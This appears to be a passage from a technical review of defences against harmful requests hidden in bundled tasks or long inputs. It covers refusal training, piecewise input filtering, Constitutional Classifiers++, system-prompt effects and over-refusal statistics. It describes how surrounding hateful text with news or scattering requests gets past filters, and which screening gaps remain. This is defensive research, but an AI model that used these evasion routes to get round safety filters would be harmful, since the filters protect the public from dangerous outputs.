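| Task used in training | Llama 1, 500 refusals | Llama 1, 2,000 refusals | Llama 2, 500 refusals | Llama 2, 2,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 57.5 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 41.8 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.3 |
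| Translation | 36.3 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Case correction | 49.3 | 41.3 | 59.5 | 65.3 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 34.5 | 33.5 | 62.3 | 59.0 |

With only ten refusals in the training data, all these rates were 93% or higher. Refusal therefore spread widely to tasks left out of the training, which counts against the idea that models learn to refuse entirely task by task. However, even the best Llama 2 run still performed 38% of the other tasks.

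Fu and colleagues recommend starting with summary because it is the most vulnerable task. The Llama 2 results support this, but for Llama 1, summary was the worst choice of the five at 500 refusals and became the best only at 2,000. At that point the model summarised only 28 of 100 ordinary news articles, so its low rate on harmful documents mostly reflects a general tendency to refuse.

The side effects were much smaller for Llama 2. After training on 500 summary refusals, it summarised 97 of the 100 news articles and 93 of 100 harmless texts from BeaverTails, compared with 97 and 95 after training on ten. Neither test includes requests from moderators or police officers who have a good reason to want a harmful document summarised, and the training teaches the model to refuse those requests too.

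The variety of tasks in the refusal training data seems to matter more than the number of examples. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on 500 refusals for case correction, it still corrected 75% of the harmful documents. When they divided the 500 equally among five tasks, the rate fell to 30%, although only 100 concerned case correction. The same mixture made Llama 1 refuse 71 of the 100 news articles.

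These results don't show that the method improves a model that already has safety training. In 2023, Llama 2 7B averaged about 16% on the four tasks other than summary, across the larger set these 100 documents came from. That is less than half the best rate after the new training. The researchers may have started from a version with little safety training, or training on the 20,000 ordinary examples may have undone some of it. They also gave the model one task at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether a preparatory task would still weaken refusal.

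Some later work changes what the training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that training a model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe works for openly malicious requests but can fail when the user hides a harmful aim in an innocent-looking one. It proposes training the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its output within the safety rules. Given a bundle of tasks, a model trained this way could do the ordinary ones and leave out the harmful one, without having to decide whether to refuse the whole prompt.

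Even when a defence judges the output, the developer still has to decide whether to allow faithful translations of harmful texts. For future work, Chu and colleagues suggest having the model look up a professional code of conduct for translators before it starts. Output-based training also gives little protection when a harmful aim is divided into steps, since each answer can be safe in isolation.

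The most direct evidence that training affects resistance to bundles comes from the Qwen3 models that Tian and Tandon tested. Size made almost no difference, with final attack success rates of 99% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97% for the 8-billion one. Post-training made a larger difference, with rates of 96% for Qwen3-4B and 73% for its Instruct version.

This comparison can't show which part of the training helped. The Instruct model may handle combined tasks better, or it may just refuse more requests of all kinds. Running the same combined tasks with a harmless request in place of the harmful one would help distinguish these explanations.

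### Screening the whole input or its worst piece

A developer can also put a safety filter in front of the model. Chu and colleagues tested four filters on the 94 hateful texts from their dataset, with translation as the task. They first gave each filter the hateful text alone. They then placed it second among four passages; the other three were news texts of 250 to 350 words each. The filter screened either this whole input or pieces of at most 300 words. People labelled the translations that got through. The table gives the harmful response rate for GPT-5.2 behind each filter.

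| Filter | Hateful text alone | With news text, screened whole | With news text, screened in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.894 | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.755 | 0.032 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

Llama Guard 3 stopped all 94 hateful texts when each was submitted alone, but at least 71 got past it when surrounded by news. Screening the input in pieces cut harmful translations to three. In the second row, GPT-5.2 translated at least 90 of the 94 texts once the filter had let them through. Gemma and Llama 2 never exceeded 0.11 behind any filter because they refused most of these inputs themselves.

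OpenAI's filter was guaranteed to score zero on the plain texts because the same service had selected them. Its large apparent lead over the others, like any difference between rows, is therefore less reliable than the changes along each row.

Screening each piece of the input separately resists dilution because the decision depends on the piece with the highest harm score, and news text elsewhere in the input can't lower that score as it would lower an average. Real filters don't literally calculate an average, and the Llama Guard models may just be less accurate on long inputs, but screening in pieces helps in either case.

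The few remaining failures may occur when a hateful text is split across two pieces, so that each piece contains only part of it, mixed with news text. Overlapping the pieces would be a natural fix, but it would require more screening.

This method fails when the pieces are harmful only in combination, as in the simulated-office tests, because no single piece has a high score. To protect against both problems, a service has to judge the pieces separately and together.

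When a filter checks a text in pieces, more pieces also mean more false alarms. Suppose it checks 300 words at a time and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, with independent errors. It will then wrongly flag about 1% of harmless 3,000-word reports and about 26% of harmless 90,000-word books. To keep the rate for books at 0.1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 300,000. Raising the threshold for flagging that far would probably make it miss more harmful pieces.

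Errors in real documents tend to cluster. A filter that wrongly flags one chapter of a crime novel may flag several, so the true rate would probably rise more slowly. Chu and colleagues did not run harmless documents through the filters, so their results show how much harm piecewise screening stops but not how many ordinary users it would block.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a filter designed partly to detect harmful content scattered across one input. The filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system used one filter for the prompt and another that checked only the answer. Testers got past it by splitting a harmful request across a long, otherwise harmless input or by having the model disguise its answer.

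The new filter checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt. A model often has to reassemble the scattered request to respond, so harm that was hard to see in the prompt can become visible once the answer begins. The prompt also helps the filter interpret an answer in coded language.

Paid testers tried to find a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious failure of the defence if a strategy got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

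| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one, both reading prompt and answer | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The paper describes the second system as having 2.2 times fewer failures per query than the first. With only two failures, that gap is weak evidence of an improvement. If the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in four. The third system's similar rate makes a real improvement more likely, although its testers had different questions and rewards. These totals also cover every kind of attack the testers tried, so they don't measure failures on scattered requests alone.

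The two-stage design partly solves the false-alarm problem. The first filter can be oversensitive because it passes suspicious exchanges to the second filter instead of blocking them. The second filter receives about 10% of traffic. A service could screen long documents the same way, using a check that takes little compute on each piece and reading the whole document carefully if any piece looks bad. In the example above, the 26% of harmless books that the first check flagged would get a second reading instead of a refusal.

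Anthropic's final version also uses the model's internal activity for a first check that takes little compute. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such strategies against the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

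Attackers also get less accurate answers when they scatter and disguise a request. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% when asked normally, but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The lower score is not much better than guessing among four options. The researchers point out that the gap between the two attacks suggests a better-designed one might preserve more of the model's ability.

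### Do safety instructions improve judgement?

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's messages. The earlier test of a safety-check instruction included no harmless texts, so it could not show whether such instructions make a model better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured these two effects separately in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Some prompts only named the priority, some gave explicit conditions for applying it, and some added what to do when in doubt. They tested 13 models on the same harmful and harmless requests under each prompt.

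Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. The table gives the published averages for three levels of clarity. The last two columns give newly calculated refusal rates that a model with those averages would have.

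| System prompt | *d*′ | *c* | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority only | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit conditions and a fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

Refusals of harmful requests rise from 75% to 80%, which alone would suggest a safer model, but refusals of harmless requests also rise, and the small change in *d*′ is within ordinary variation. To refuse 80% of harmful requests while still refusing only 4.6% of harmless ones, the model would need a *d*′ of about 2.53.

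Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, the clearest prompts stop about five more of them but also make the model refuse about 1,250 more harmless ones. The second figure is too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in this test were written to sound dangerous.

Whether the prompt prioritised refusing or answering had a similar effect. All 13 models refused more readily when it prioritised refusing. This priority accounted for 29% of the variation in readiness to refuse that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d*′.

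The study has some weaknesses. A small language model labelled the responses without seeing the requests, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample. A response that declines the harmful part and offers a safe alternative counts as a non-refusal, so *d*′ can understate how well a model handles harmful requests. The three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, but the main pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth left them out.

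They used separate requests, so their finding may not hold for instructions aimed at combined tasks. The earlier long-context experiment is closer to combined tasks because it told models to consider whether scattered information could be harmful when combined. Applying the same formulas to its published rates gives mixed results. For GPT-5.2, *d*′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.5, but *c* fell from 0.64 to −0.60, so most of the change came from the model refusing more readily. For GPT-4.1, *d*′ rose from about 1.0 to 2.8, so it became much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

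These values are rough because that experiment did not scatter the harmless questions as it did the harmful aims, and it counted any response short of full compliance as safe. Still, the GPT-4.1 result suggests that an instruction can improve a model's judgement when it points to something the model would otherwise overlook.

### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues describe a game in which an attacker looks for the combination of disguises that the defender guards against least. They propose giving the attacker false information about which combination that is. The system might appear to accept a harmful request but return a useless answer, so that the attacker concentrates on a combination the defender has prepared for.

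In theory, this removes the advantage of having many combinations. The defender no longer has to spread its effort over all of them and can guard one false weak point for each aim. If the budget *c* is a whole number, the attacker's success rate becomes

*J* = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₒ), where the sum covers the *c* most likely aims

With one aim and a budget of 5, the attacker's success rate falls to zero no matter how many combinations exist. The benefit is much smaller when the attacker could have many aims. With 100 equally likely aims and ten combinations, the same budget lowers the success rate only from 99.5% to 95%.

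The reductions reported in the experiments are large. The first column below gives the share of responses that both passed the filter and helped with the harmful aim. The last column is calculated from the published reductions.

| Model | Without the defence | Reduction | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25% | 68% | 8% |
| Vicuna | 21% | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 71% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 40% | 31% |
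| Llama 4 | 41% | 66% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 60% | 19% |

On a second set of requests, the reductions were 54% for Llama 4 and 41% for GPT-4.1.

However, Wu and colleagues only simulated the deception, by forcing the attacker to use the best-defended options, so the figures show what would happen if it worked perfectly. A useful comparison would be an attacker who chooses at random, because a service might achieve part of the same reduction by revealing nothing about its weak points. The attacker also used only one disguise at a time, so the results don't show how well the defence handles combinations.

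A real version would have other problems. An attacker who can check the answers may notice that they are useless. If the system mistook an honest user for an attacker, the user might rely on a plausible but useless answer, which could be worse than a refusal.

### What developers report

Developers now test conversations as well as single prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the two kinds of test separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Resistance to single prompts and resistance over a conversation can therefore change independently between releases.

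Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both settings. Anthropic also says the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. To tell whether the instructions improved its judgement or only made it more cautious, you would need to know how often it handled harmful requests well and how often it refused benign ones, both with and without the instructions.

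Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about where a request is leading earlier in the conversation than previous models did. This could help against a series of tasks with a harmful end, because by asking early the model gets information that later steps might not contain. Its overall performance was comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6.

A general multi-turn score doesn't measure whether one task makes a model more likely to comply with the next, since the final requests may differ from those in the single-turn test. Developers could measure this by sending the same final request alone, after an ordinary task on the same text, and after an unrelated exchange of the same length. They could also run all three versions on harmless texts, to check whether a model that refuses more harmful requests is just refusing more requests of every kind.
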